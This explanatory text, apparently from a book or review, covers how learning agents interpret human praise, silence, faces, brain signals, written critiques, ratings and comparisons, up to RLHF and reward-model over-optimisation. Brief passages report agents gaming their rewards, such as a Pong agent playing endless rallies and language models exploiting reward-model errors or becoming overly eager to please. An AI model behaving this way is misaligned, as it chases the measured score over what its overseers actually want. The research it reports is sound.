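The number β (beta) controls how reliable the learner assumes the teacher to be. The researchers set it to 2, so full praise has a likelihood of 0.88 if the action was correct and 0.12 if it wasn't. Full praise therefore multiplies the odds that the action was correct by about 7.4. Half-strength praise multiplies them by 2.7, and a response of 0 leaves them unchanged.

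For the robot in cell 4, the learner adds up the feedback for each move, doubles the sum and takes the exponential. This gives e^3.2, or 24.5, for driving, 3.3 for creeping and 0.4 for backing away, so driving has 87% of the total. The fading praise does no harm because every positive response, however small, is further evidence for driving.

The advantage learner in the same example also added up the signals, except that it didn't double them and it chose its moves at random according to the resulting probabilities. In a case this simple, the two readings lead to nearly the same learning rule, although they make different claims about what people mean. A trainer can therefore teach a message learner without intending the feedback as a message, as long as praise mostly follows correct actions.

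The difference becomes larger when the learner has expectations about whole policies. One group of message learners considered all 2,592 possible policies equally likely. Another considered only 398, each of which would be best for some assignment of +1, 0 or −1 to every tile. Restricting the list lets a learner draw conclusions about tiles it hasn't visited, but it slowed teaching in this task. Praise on the path initially led the learner to conclude that the path itself was the goal.

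An earlier method called Advise takes a similar approach with simpler feedback. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), it treats each response as a "right" or "wrong" label that is correct with probability C. If C is 0.8, each "right" multiplies the odds that the action is right by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each "wrong" divides them by 4, so a mistaken label cancels one accurate label instead of permanently ruling out the right action.

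### Right move or permitted place?

Interpreting praise and blame as messages doesn't settle what the messages are about. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 teachers in their first experiment by their responses, 15 fell into a group that praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 responded to where the dog ended up, praising it for stepping onto a path tile even when it was walking away from the house. The remaining eight fitted neither pattern.

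A learner that takes "good" to mean "correct move" would get contradictory lessons from those 16 teachers, because they praised going forward and going back. The teachers probably understood the task, since 11 of them had mentioned the house when describing what the dog should learn. They may have planned to teach "stay on the path" first and the destination later, or assumed that the dog could tell path from garden. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier report of the same experiment, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) acknowledge that their message model doesn't fully explain this pattern or the fading of praise. They also identified only one teacher of the 39 whose feedback suited a reward maximiser.

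The tasks were also very small. On nine tiles with four correct moves, a teacher always knows the right move and can mark each step. If the teacher knows only what the result should look like, there may be no correct move to signal, and a single reward at the end might come more naturally.

Teachers may also change their approach if they have time to see that it isn't working. Many of Sophie's teachers tried object rewards at first and stopped when these had no special effect. Sophie's teachers as a group also gave more rewards per action over the first three quarters of the session, apparently because they realised that Sophie was learning from them. Some of VI-TAMER's trainers punished more when their agents were far-sighted. Ho and colleagues' teachers had at most 100 steps with their learner, so their persistence shows how people begin to teach, but not necessarily how they would teach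 after a month with the same robot. Still, if owners need a month of failure to learn to use a product correctly, the product has a design problem.

Even if people mainly use praise and blame to send messages, their choice of signal isn't arbitrary. Ho and colleagues point out that nobody would naturally use a shock to mean "correct" and a biscuit to mean "wrong". They expect people to mix incentives and messages in many settings. Their experiments used virtual dogs and a virtual child, so they don't show how real dogs and children interpret praise.

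Recent work draws on these findings but doesn't settle which reading is right. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes human feedback as an advantage and cites the 2017 dog experiment as its evidence. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people rated agents in three games and often gave very different ratings to nearly identical behaviour at different times. Policy-dependent feedback could produce this pattern, because behaviour that impresses a trainer early on may look ordinary later. But unlike MacGlashan and colleagues, the researchers didn't vary what people believed about the agent's usual behaviour, so inattention or a changing reaction time could also explain the pattern.

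## Words, faces, clicks and silence as feedback

Most of the trainers described so far pressed keys or moved sliders, so the program knew that a signal was feedback and whether it was positive. People usually react less formally. They laugh, frown, say "not like that" or do nothing at all. To turn such a reaction into a number, a designer has to decide:

- whether it is feedback at all
- what it refers to
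- whether it is positive or negative
- how strong it is

Suppose someone laughs when the corridor robot bumps into a wall. They may be laughing at a message on their phone. If they are laughing at the robot, the reason could be the bump or the odd route that led to it. The laugh could express delight or scorn, and a loud laugh doesn't necessarily mean more than a quiet one.

### Cobot

*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes an early attempt to learn from everyday reactions. For five months, a program called Cobot learned from the people who chatted in the Living Room of LambdaMOO, a text-based online world set in an imaginary mansion.

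Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise sports or politics in one of four ways, comment on the mood in the room, introduce two people, or start a "roll call" in one of two ways. A roll call was a local word game in which someone announced a sentiment, such as being tired of a news story, and everyone who agreed joined in.

Users could type a command to reward or punish Cobot, which made it clear that they were giving feedback and whether it was positive. They also had playful commands to use on each other, such as "hug" and "spank". The researchers counted these as rewards and punishments too, but gave them smaller values than the explicit commands.

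The program credited each signal to the most recent of the nine actions. This was sometimes wrong, because some users were rewarding or punishing Cobot for its answers to questions or its conversation instead. Cobot also ranked its favourite playmates, and *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that users competed to move up the list. The program would have counted a hug as a reward even if the user gave it only to improve their ranking.

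Over the five months, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. Of these users, 218 gave 20 or fewer, while one, called User M, gave 594. Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and combined the policies of whoever was in the room, so User M's tastes couldn't dominate when User M was away.

For most users, the learned policy was close to random, because they gave too little feedback or had no consistent preference. For User M, a dedicated trainer, it chose roll calls 99% of the time, compared with 22% for random choice. For User S, another dedicated trainer, it chose comments on the room 38% of the time, compared with 11% for random choice. When either user was present, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that user's preferences. Some preferences also depended on the situation, and one user particularly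 disliked roll calls when there had already been several.

Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, which would normally be a sign of failure. Isbell and colleagues give two explanations: users' tastes changed as the novelty wore off, and satisfied users stopped giving feedback. Users M and S gave less feedback over time, even though Cobot had learned what they liked. The researchers therefore judged Cobot by whether the policy it learned for each user matched that user's pattern of rewards. This comparison shows that Cobot learned what its trainers rewarded, but not whether they enjoyed its company more.

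### What silence means

A satisfied user's silence is a form of approval, but many algorithms can't interpret it that way. TAMER ignores silence. According to *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), Cobot's algorithm treated it as a reward of 0. If an agent counts silence as 0 and averages its rewards, an action that gets +1 three times and then silence seven times drops from an average of 1 to 0.3, although nobody has objected to it.

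Loftin and colleagues argue that the meaning of silence depends on the trainer. A clicker trainer typically rewards correct behaviour and does nothing otherwise, so silence means the dog got it wrong. If a trainer only scolds, silence means the dog got it right.

To find out how people use silence, the researchers asked volunteers to teach a cartoon dog to chase rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The volunteers could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers sorted 227 training sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the incorrect ones:

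| Strategy | Usually responds to | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Correct and incorrect actions | 93 |
| Mainly rewards | Correct actions | 125 |
| Mainly punishes | Incorrect actions | 6 |
| Inactive | Neither | 3 |

These proportions may not be typical, because the researchers recruited some of the volunteers from dog-training groups. When they repeated the task with paid workers recruited online, 86% of 519 sessions were balanced and only 11% used mainly rewards. Replacing the dog with a robot made no significant difference.

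### A probability model of silence

In Loftin and colleagues' model, the trainer first judges whether the action was correct, and is mistaken with probability ε (epsilon). A trainer who thinks it was correct stays silent with probability μ₊ (mu plus) and otherwise gives a reward. A trainer who thinks it was wrong stays silent with probability μ₋ (mu minus) and otherwise gives a punishment. The probability of silence is therefore

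P(silence | action correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | action wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

A trainer might misjudge 5% of actions and stay silent after 10% of those they judge correct and 90% of those they judge wrong. If the action was correct, the probability of silence is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14. If it was wrong, the probability is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86. The table compares this trainer with two others who also misjudge 5% of actions. The last column assumes that, before the trainer responds, the action is equally likely to be correct or wrong.

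| Trainer | μ₊ | μ₋ | P(silence), correct | P(silence), wrong | Chance the action was correct, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 14% |
| Mainly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 86% |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% |

When a trainer mainly gives rewards, each silence divides the odds that the action was correct by about 6. An explicit punishment divides them by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, whatever the trainer's strategy, so two silences from this trainer are stronger evidence against an action than one punishment.

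The researchers built this model into an algorithm called SABL, short for "strategy-aware Bayesian learning". SABL needs to know the trainer's strategy in advance. A second version, I-SABL, infers it. If earlier rewards have already shown which action is correct when a rat comes from the left, I-SABL can check whether the trainer still responds when the dog takes that action. For each situation, it then chooses the action with the highest

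w × (rewards − punishments) + u × silences

where w is positive and u depends on the inferred strategy. If silence suggests that an action was correct, u is positive, and if silence suggests that it was wrong, u is negative. For the trainer in the first row, a learner that was certain of the strategy would use weights of about 2.9 and −1.8.

### How much feedback the model saves

In the first study with volunteers, the dog learned the whole task in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% with an algorithm that averaged rewards and ignored silence, and 19% with one that counted silence as 0. But this version of SABL assumed a balanced trainer, so it learned nothing from silence either. Its advantage must have come from treating explicit feedback as evidence of the correct action instead of as an amount to average.

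The second study is a better test of silence because it compared SABL with I-SABL. The dog learned the whole task in 50% of sessions with I-SABL and 23% with SABL. Nearly all of these volunteers had trained dogs before, and most mainly gave rewards, so the conditions favoured I-SABL.

In the volunteer studies, the researchers measured how many actions the dog needed. The figures on how much feedback was saved come instead from simulated trainers that taught an agent one of 192 possible tasks in a grid. The table shows the average number of actions and explicit signals the agent needed before it identified the right task as the most likely one.

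| Simulated trainer | I-SABL: actions | I-SABL: signals | SABL, ignoring silence: actions | SABL, ignoring silence: signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44.4 | 39.1 | 46.7 | 40.5 |
| Mainly rewards | 68.7 | 54.1 | 152.8 | 71.4 |
| Mainly punishes | 76.2 | 14.8 | 190.9 | 37.4 |

I-SABL needed 60% fewer signals when the trainer mainly punished. Such a trainer has less to punish as the agent improves, and the agent can take each silence as confirmation that it is right. With a trainer who mainly rewarded, it needed 24% fewer signals, but the margins of error overlap. SABL usually failed to learn the task when the researchers gave it the opposite of the trainer's true strategy, so misreading silence is worse than ignoring it.

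Unlike the simulated trainers, real trainers don't behave exactly as the model assumes. About 85% of sessions in the first volunteer study followed one strategy throughout, but one participant reported rewarding every correct response at first and only occasional ones later. That trainer's silence therefore meant "wrong" early on but very little by the end. The model also doesn't account for trainers who stop watching. If I-SABL has inferred that a trainer mainly gives rewards and the trainer then leaves the room, it will treat every subsequent silence as evidence that its actions are wrong.

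### Faces

A camera can pick up reactions that the trainer makes no effort to send. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, filmed 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, as they trained a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario. The researchers told some visitors that their facial expressions would also train the agent, although only keypresses did so during the visit. They also showed some a ranking of the agents trained by their family or friends.

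The researchers then trained a neural network to predict, from two seconds of video around each keypress, whether the visitor had pressed the positive or the negative key. On people who were not in the training data, its accuracy was 66% for visitors with neither the instruction nor the ranking, 70% with the instruction, 73% with the ranking and 78% with both. Random guessing was right about half the time. Visitors who thought their faces counted moved them more, so part of the gain probably came from posed expressions.

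If the network is equally accurate for positive and negative reactions, a prediction with 78% accuracy changes the odds that a reaction was positive by a factor of about 3.5, and one with 66% accuracy by only about 1.9. An agent can still learn from such weak evidence if it gets enough. But the visitors had already made the hardest decision, whether they were reacting to the agent, by pressing a key. The network never had to distinguish a smile at Mario from a smile at a relative across the room, and the researchers acknowledge that people smile for many reasons unrelated to the agent.

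Li and colleagues tested whether predicted feedback was good enough for learning by replaying the recorded games with the network's predictions in place of the keypresses. In the group with 78% accuracy, the agent scored around 10 points, compared with about 20 when it received the correct sign every time. In the other groups, it did only slightly better than with random feedback.

The strength of the feedback also mattered. Agents first learned to run to the right, which earned the most points, and then got worse as visitors tried to teach them extras such as picking up mushrooms. The agents later recovered with the original feedback, which had different weights at different steps, but not when the researchers kept only its sign. Loftin and colleagues had ignored strength because a trainer who presses a key five times may be frustrated rather than especially sure. But their task had one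 fixed goal, and many of Mario's trainers changed what they were teaching. Strong feedback may be more useful when an agent has to unlearn something.

### Brain signals

When people notice an error, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response, called an *error-related potential*, that electrodes on the scalp can detect. According to Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, the response has a negative peak between 80 and 300 milliseconds after the event and a positive peak between 200 and 500 milliseconds. The response is faster than most people can press a key and takes no deliberate effort.

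Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, used the brain's error response to teach a robot arm what hand gestures meant. Seven people each chose their own gestures for left, right and forward. The arm responded to each gesture with a movement, and a program checked the person's brain activity for an error response. The reward was 0 if it found one and 1 if it didn't. The arm made one movement at a time and then paused, so it was clear which movement the response referred to.

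The program's balanced accuracy was 90%. This is the average of the share of errors it detected and the share of correct movements it recognised as correct. Balanced accuracy ranged from 73% to 98% across the seven people, and the program missed about half of the errors for two of them. The arm chose the right movement 92% of the time. The researchers had pre-trained it with simulated perfect feedback, but learning was also stable in a test with one person and no pre-training.

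Even an accurate detector gives many false alarms when errors are rare. On average, the program detected 87% of errors and wrongly reported an error after 7% of correct movements. If an arm makes 8 errors in 100 movements, the program would give about 7 true alarms and 6 false ones. The reward rule also treats the absence of an error response as praise, much as SABL would with a trainer who mainly punishes, so the arm may receive a reward for a mistake if the person's attention wanders.

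Detection accuracy seems to matter a great deal for learning. In extensions of the gesture experiment, it had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.97 with how well the robot learned, according to the review *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*. However, Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, reports that a simulated arm learned to move a can around obstacles about as well with brain signals as with a detailed hand-written reward, even when the detector was only slightly better than chance. The signals were old recordings from 12 people who had not been watching this arm, so the experiment shows how much noise the learning can tolerate, but not whether an observer's brain would respond usefully to the arm's behaviour.

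The designer must also choose how much weight to give the signal. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), an agent that handled objects succeeded 22% of the time without brain signals, 37% with a weight of 0.3 and 14% with a weight of 0.5. The results varied so widely within each setting that the best weight is uncertain.

### Free language

A sentence often makes clear what it is about, which a smile can't do. "The red ones are worth nothing" refers to red objects no matter when the speaker says it. In 2021, Theodore Sumers and colleagues used this property to teach agents with unrestricted language. They recorded people teaching other people in a cooperative game, then built programs to take the learner's place.

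Two of the programs used sentiment analysis, which estimates how positive or negative a piece of text is. They identified the game features each remark referred to and used the remark's sentiment to estimate their value. The remark about red objects would lower the estimated value of red, while "nice work" would raise the estimated value of whatever the learner had just collected. All the programs learned from human teachers. One program that added assumptions about what speakers usually imply did nearly as well as human learners.

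Judging a remark by sentiment alone can give the reward the wrong sign. "Don't stop" is encouragement, though both words can sound negative, and "try the left one" is advice with hardly any sentiment. A language model can usually interpret such remarks, so researchers can now also train it on the words themselves, without first converting them into scores.

### Learning from written criticism

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much they compress verbal feedback, from those that use the full text of a criticism to those that reduce it to a single number. The survey distinguishes training from a simpler use of criticism, in which a model reads "step 3 has an error" and corrects its answer. This improves that one answer but leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the model may make the same mistake next time.

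Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, had a model answer a question, read a criticism of its answer and try again. When they trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding both attempts, the second answer improved but the first hardly did. The model had learned to use criticism, but most users won't supply any before they see an answer.

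Their first solution treats the revised answer as a lesson for the first attempt. The model writes the revision with the criticism in view, but training raises the probability of writing the same text in response to the original question alone. The amount depends on

advantage = reward for the revision − average reward for first attempts

Suppose two of eight first attempts are correct and all eight revisions are correct. If the algorithm compared the revisions only with each other, as GRPO would, every advantage would be 0. Comparing them with the first attempts' average reward of 0.25 instead gives every revision an advantage of +0.75. A revision that was still wrong would have an advantage of −0.25.

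The second solution trains the model to predict the criticism of its own answer. Every word of the criticism then provides a training signal, even if every attempt fails and gets the same reward. A model trained this way can also criticise and revise its own work when no judge is available. Both methods did better than GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

*Critique-GRPO* (2025) also combines written and numerical feedback, by training on a model's first answers and its revisions together. It outperformed methods that used only numerical feedback across eight reasoning tasks. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) uses only written feedback. The model learns which answers go with which comments, much as an image generator learns which pictures go with which captions. A developer can then ask for an answer that fits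 a favourable comment. The researchers hope the model will be able to combine comments it has seen separately, as image generators do with captions.

All these methods depend on the quality of the criticism. Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, and that a model cannot find a mistake caused by something it doesn't know. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that if a language model writes the criticism, training may also reinforce that model's biases.

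### What a number leaves out, and why people still use one

An editor might score two summaries 6 out of 10 but say of one, "Accurate, but you left out the deadline," and of the other, "You included the deadline, but it's the wrong date." The comments show that the first summary needs an addition and the second a correction, which the scores don't. A single score also can't express a conditional judgment such as "Fine for a friend, too blunt for a customer." Turing's "unemotional" channels would have carried this kind of information.

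Much of the case for keeping numerical scores is practical. A trainer can press a key in under a second, but may need minutes to write a useful criticism. Learning from revisions also takes more computation, because the model has to write a second answer. Numbers work with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm. A program can average the scores of 1,000 judges, or subtract the group's mean from each, but there is no equally simple way to average 1,000 criticisms that ask for different changes. Song and colleagues themselves describe reinforcement learning from scalar rewards as "remarkably effective at scale", even though each reward carries little information.

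A numerical reward can also protect against bad verbal criticism. A judge's criticism may be detailed, confident and wrong, and a model that follows it will produce a worse answer. In Song and colleagues' first method, that answer gets a low reward, so training makes it less likely. This safeguard works only if the reward is more reliable than the criticism. A biased judge who supplies both may reward the model for following bad advice.

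## Scores, comparisons and models of the judge

An algorithm that needs numbers could get them by asking people for scores. A rater might score each of the robot's runs out of ten, so nobody would have to interpret a laugh or a silence. But the same score can mean different things from different people, or from one person on different days.

### What a mark out of ten measures

*Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes one reviewer who gives five stars to anything that isn't bad, and another who saves five stars for products that exceed expectations. If the first reviewer rates product A and the second rates product B, A can get the higher score even though both reviewers would prefer B.

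Some raters ignore most of the scale. In *DialFork* (2026), a study of whether chatbots follow set procedures, raters used a slider from 0 to 100 to score how closely the chatbot followed the procedure. One rater used almost only the two ends, judging whether the chatbot followed the procedure rather than how closely. Leaving this rater out changed the average ratings by less than 3 points, but a reward model trained only on this rater's scores would learn a very different scale.

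People tend to choose the labelled points on a scale. In a taste experiment, *Variation in TAS2R receptor genes explains differential bitterness of two common antibiotics*, the researchers told participants to use the whole length of the scale instead of only clicking on descriptions such as "weak" and "strong", which is indirect evidence that people do this. The choice of labels also affects answers. In *Designing questionnaires*, a survey of patients, 80% chose the best of three verbal labels on one question about nurses, while only 48% gave a 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. The numbers at the ends of the scale matter too. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) cites a study in which people chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10 with the same verbal labels.

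A reinforcement learning algorithm also adds up the marks, so it treats one reward of 4 as being as good as two rewards of 2. However, *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* notes that a pain rating of 4 may not mean twice as much pain as a rating of 2.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had scored the same thing more than once. In the PRISM dataset, one person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to an exchange in which a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

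The researchers argue that many such scores don't reflect a preference. Nobody has a considered view on a routine greeting, but raters still have to score it. On harder questions, people may form an opinion on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. Averaging would cancel these errors if they were random, but the less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, by 13 points on average. Removing them changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. This doesn't show that the consistent raters were right, since someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such filtering produces better reward models.

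Raters' judgments also drift over time. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people marked which uses of a rhetorical device in research papers they found annoying. One marked 5.6% of recent examples in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. When the researchers secretly repeated 80 items, one rater gave the same label as before 61 times and the other 67 times. Tiredness or boredom can cause sharper changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a worker, chosen as an extreme case, who labelled photographs almost perfectly for about 120 images and then got much worse.

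### How often raters agree with each other

Two raters in *Clash of Languages* (2026) rated the political lean of 95 passages on a five-level scale. They chose the same level for 62.1% of passages and were within one level of each other for 89.5%. They mostly agreed on the direction of the lean but disagreed about its strength.

People still disagree when asked to choose between two answers. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the experts' agreement was about 43% of the way from chance to perfect. This fraction, called *kappa*, was 0.50 for questions about law and 0.35 for the arts.

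Raters can disagree in more ways when they have more options. In *SocialArena* (2026), with four possible labels, three raters all agreed on 39.2% of items, two of the three agreed on 52.5%, and all three differed on 8.3%. Much of the disagreement may be over close cases. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of the pairs they disagreed on, one person called a tie and another picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they usually picked the same one. The researchers had dropped a sixth person, who agreed less with the others. At the higher end, people in *TaP* (2025) agreed on nearly 80% of 300 comparisons. Language models acting as judges agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, though shared biases could also produce such agreement.

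### Asking which is better

Comparisons avoid some of the problems with rating scales. A judge who gives everything five stars and a judge who never gives five stars can still agree that B is better than A. Judges also don't need to remember what they meant by a 7 last week.

Researchers have used both scores and rankings to evaluate machine translation. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the field's main annual competition used scores in 2006 and 2007, then switched to rankings in 2008 because they took less effort and raters agreed more. In 2017 it returned to scores, now from 0 to 100. Kocmi and colleagues found that scores worked better when raters first marked the errors in each translation. These scores put 94.9% of pairs of translation systems in the same order as a detailed expert evaluation.

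Scores can work well if the question is clear. When Han and colleagues had people rate how positive product reviews were, a simple slider was among the most reliable methods. A single rating had a reliability of 0.74, where 1 is perfect, and an average of ten had 0.96. Scoring also takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair. Scoring 100 items takes 100 judgments, while comparing every pair takes 4,950. A reward model avoids most of these comparisons because it can learn from a small sample of pairs.

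### The Bradley-Terry formula

To turn choices into rewards, most researchers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each option has a hidden reward, r, and that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

| Reward of A minus reward of B | How often judges choose A |
|---|---|
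| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

The formula can also be used to calculate the difference in reward from the judges' choices. If judges choose A over B 73% of the time, the difference is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. If they choose B over C equally often, then A, B and C could have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the formula predicts that judges will choose A over C 88% of the time. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

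### What comparisons leave open

The formula predicts the same choices from rewards of 102, 101 and 100 as from 2, 1 and 0, so comparisons can't determine the zero point. If the judge prefers the first of two replies, the record can be the same whether both are excellent or both are terrible. The missing zero point is mostly harmless for a language model that gets one reward per reply, because training depends on which replies to a prompt are better than others. It would matter for an agent that decides when an episode ends, because adding 0.5 to the reward for every step could create the positive reward cycles that kept VI-TAMER's agents walking in circles.

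Comparisons may also fail to show how strong a preference is. In the formula, a stronger preference means more consistent choices, so a judge who picks A over B 73% of the time presumably sees only a modest difference. If a judge always prefers A to B and B to C, however, the choices don't show how large the differences are. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit the order, but so do 100, 1 and 0. No finite difference in reward gives a probability of exactly 100%, so the size of the learned difference depends on the settings of the training program.

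Differences between judges cause another problem. Suppose adding a joke makes a reply worth 1 more to 60 out of 100 judges and 5 less to the other 40. On average, the joke lowers the reply's worth by 1.4. But the reply with the joke wins 60% of comparisons, so the formula gives it a reward 0.41 higher, just as it would if every judge mildly preferred the joke.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

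Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses comparisons to train an agent. For a language model, the usual steps are:

1. Developers start with a model that has already learned to follow instructions, usually from examples that people wrote. They keep a frozen copy, called the *reference model*.
2. The model writes two or more replies to each of many prompts, and people choose the better ones.
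3. The developers fit a reward model to these choices. It reads a prompt and a reply and outputs one number.
4. The language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO makes high-scoring replies more likely.

In step 3, the training program adjusts the reward model to reduce

loss = −ln P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply)

with P from the Bradley-Terry formula. If the chosen reply scores 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31, and the program pushes the two scores in the right direction.

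Step 4 includes a penalty for straying from the reference model. For a prompt x and a reply y, the training reward is

reward model's score − η × ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model writes the reply, π₀(y|x) is the reference model's probability, and η (eta) sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a reply 20 times as likely, the logarithm is about 3, so with η = 0.1 the penalty is 0.3. The average of this logarithm over the trained model's replies is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another.

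The best policy under this penalty multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(score/η) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reference model has only two replies, which it finds equally likely, and one scores 1 higher. With η = 1, the trained model chooses the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time. This rises to 88% with η = 0.5 and to more than 99.99% with η = 0.1. With a weak penalty, a small difference in score can therefore determine almost every choice, even if it doesn't reflect a real difference in quality.

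### Backflips from 900 comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this approach could train deep neural networks on complex tasks with simulated robots and Atari games. People watched two clips of one to two seconds each and said which was better, that the two were equal or that they couldn't tell. The reward model assigned a reward to each moment, and the Bradley-Terry formula compared the totals for the two clips.

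The researchers allowed for careless answers by assuming that people respond at random 10% of the time. Under this assumption, a person has at most a 95% chance of choosing the option with the higher reward, however large the difference, so one mistaken answer doesn't drastically change the model's reward estimates.

On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results were more mixed on the Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. Agents improved on most games but never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In Enduro, a racing game, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car.

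The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without a programmed reward. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people's comparisons were more consistent than their scores. They also tested how well a reward model learned from comparisons and from numerical totals, both generated from the true reward. Comparisons worked much better in the robotics tasks, but neither was consistently better in the Atari games. Because this test didn't use human feedback, the results don't show how human scores would have performed.

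### A model in place of the judge

A reward model solves most of the practical problems of using a human trainer. A TAMER agent had to infer which of its recent actions a keypress applied to. With a reward model, the judge can take as long as necessary to assess a particular clip or reply, and the judgment is recorded for that item. The agent doesn't have to wait for the judge during training, because the reward model scores new behaviour almost instantly.

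Christiano and colleagues estimated that learning a reward model also reduced the human feedback needed by a factor of about 1,000. Their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours. At the US minimum wage, this would have cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing.

Part of the credit assignment problem remains within each clip. If a judge prefers one two-second clip to another, the comparison doesn't show which moment was better, and the model has to learn this from comparisons of other clips. Shorter clips would narrow down the possible moments, but people needed time to understand what was happening. The researchers found that longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame.

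The model also makes mistakes that its human judges would not. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. A Pong agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless, repetitive rallies. Early behaviour hadn't included such rallies, so no judge had compared one with a winning shot. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

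Some of the error comes from the judges. In the study of research reports, a model trained on the experts' choices correctly predicted 65.7% of the choices it wasn't trained on. The researchers treated the experts' 71.4% agreement with each other as a practical ceiling. That ceiling is probably too low for a model that learns to predict the majority, since always predicting the majority choice of the three experts would match about 86% of their individual choices.

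### Over-optimisation

At first, training a language model to score higher with the reward model usually improves its replies. If training continues, the score can keep rising while the replies stop improving and then get worse. This is called *over-optimisation*. The RLHF Book also describes a milder form, in which no single exploit is measurable but the model becomes wordy, rigid or too eager to please.

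Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying people for many labels. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of the human judge to label 100,000 pairs of replies, and trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold model.

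One way to optimise is to write *n* replies and keep the one with the highest score, which is called *best-of-n sampling*. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

for best-of-*n*, where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score rises to a peak of 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 replies. At d = 5 it is back to 0, where it started. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted what happened with 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

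Part of the explanation is that a search for high scores also finds replies that the reward model overrates. Suppose the model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, with equal variance in each. Replies that score 4 above average are then, on average, only 2 above average in quality. But quality would still rise with the score, only more slowly, so the eventual fall must have another cause, such as unusual replies on which the reward model's errors are much larger.

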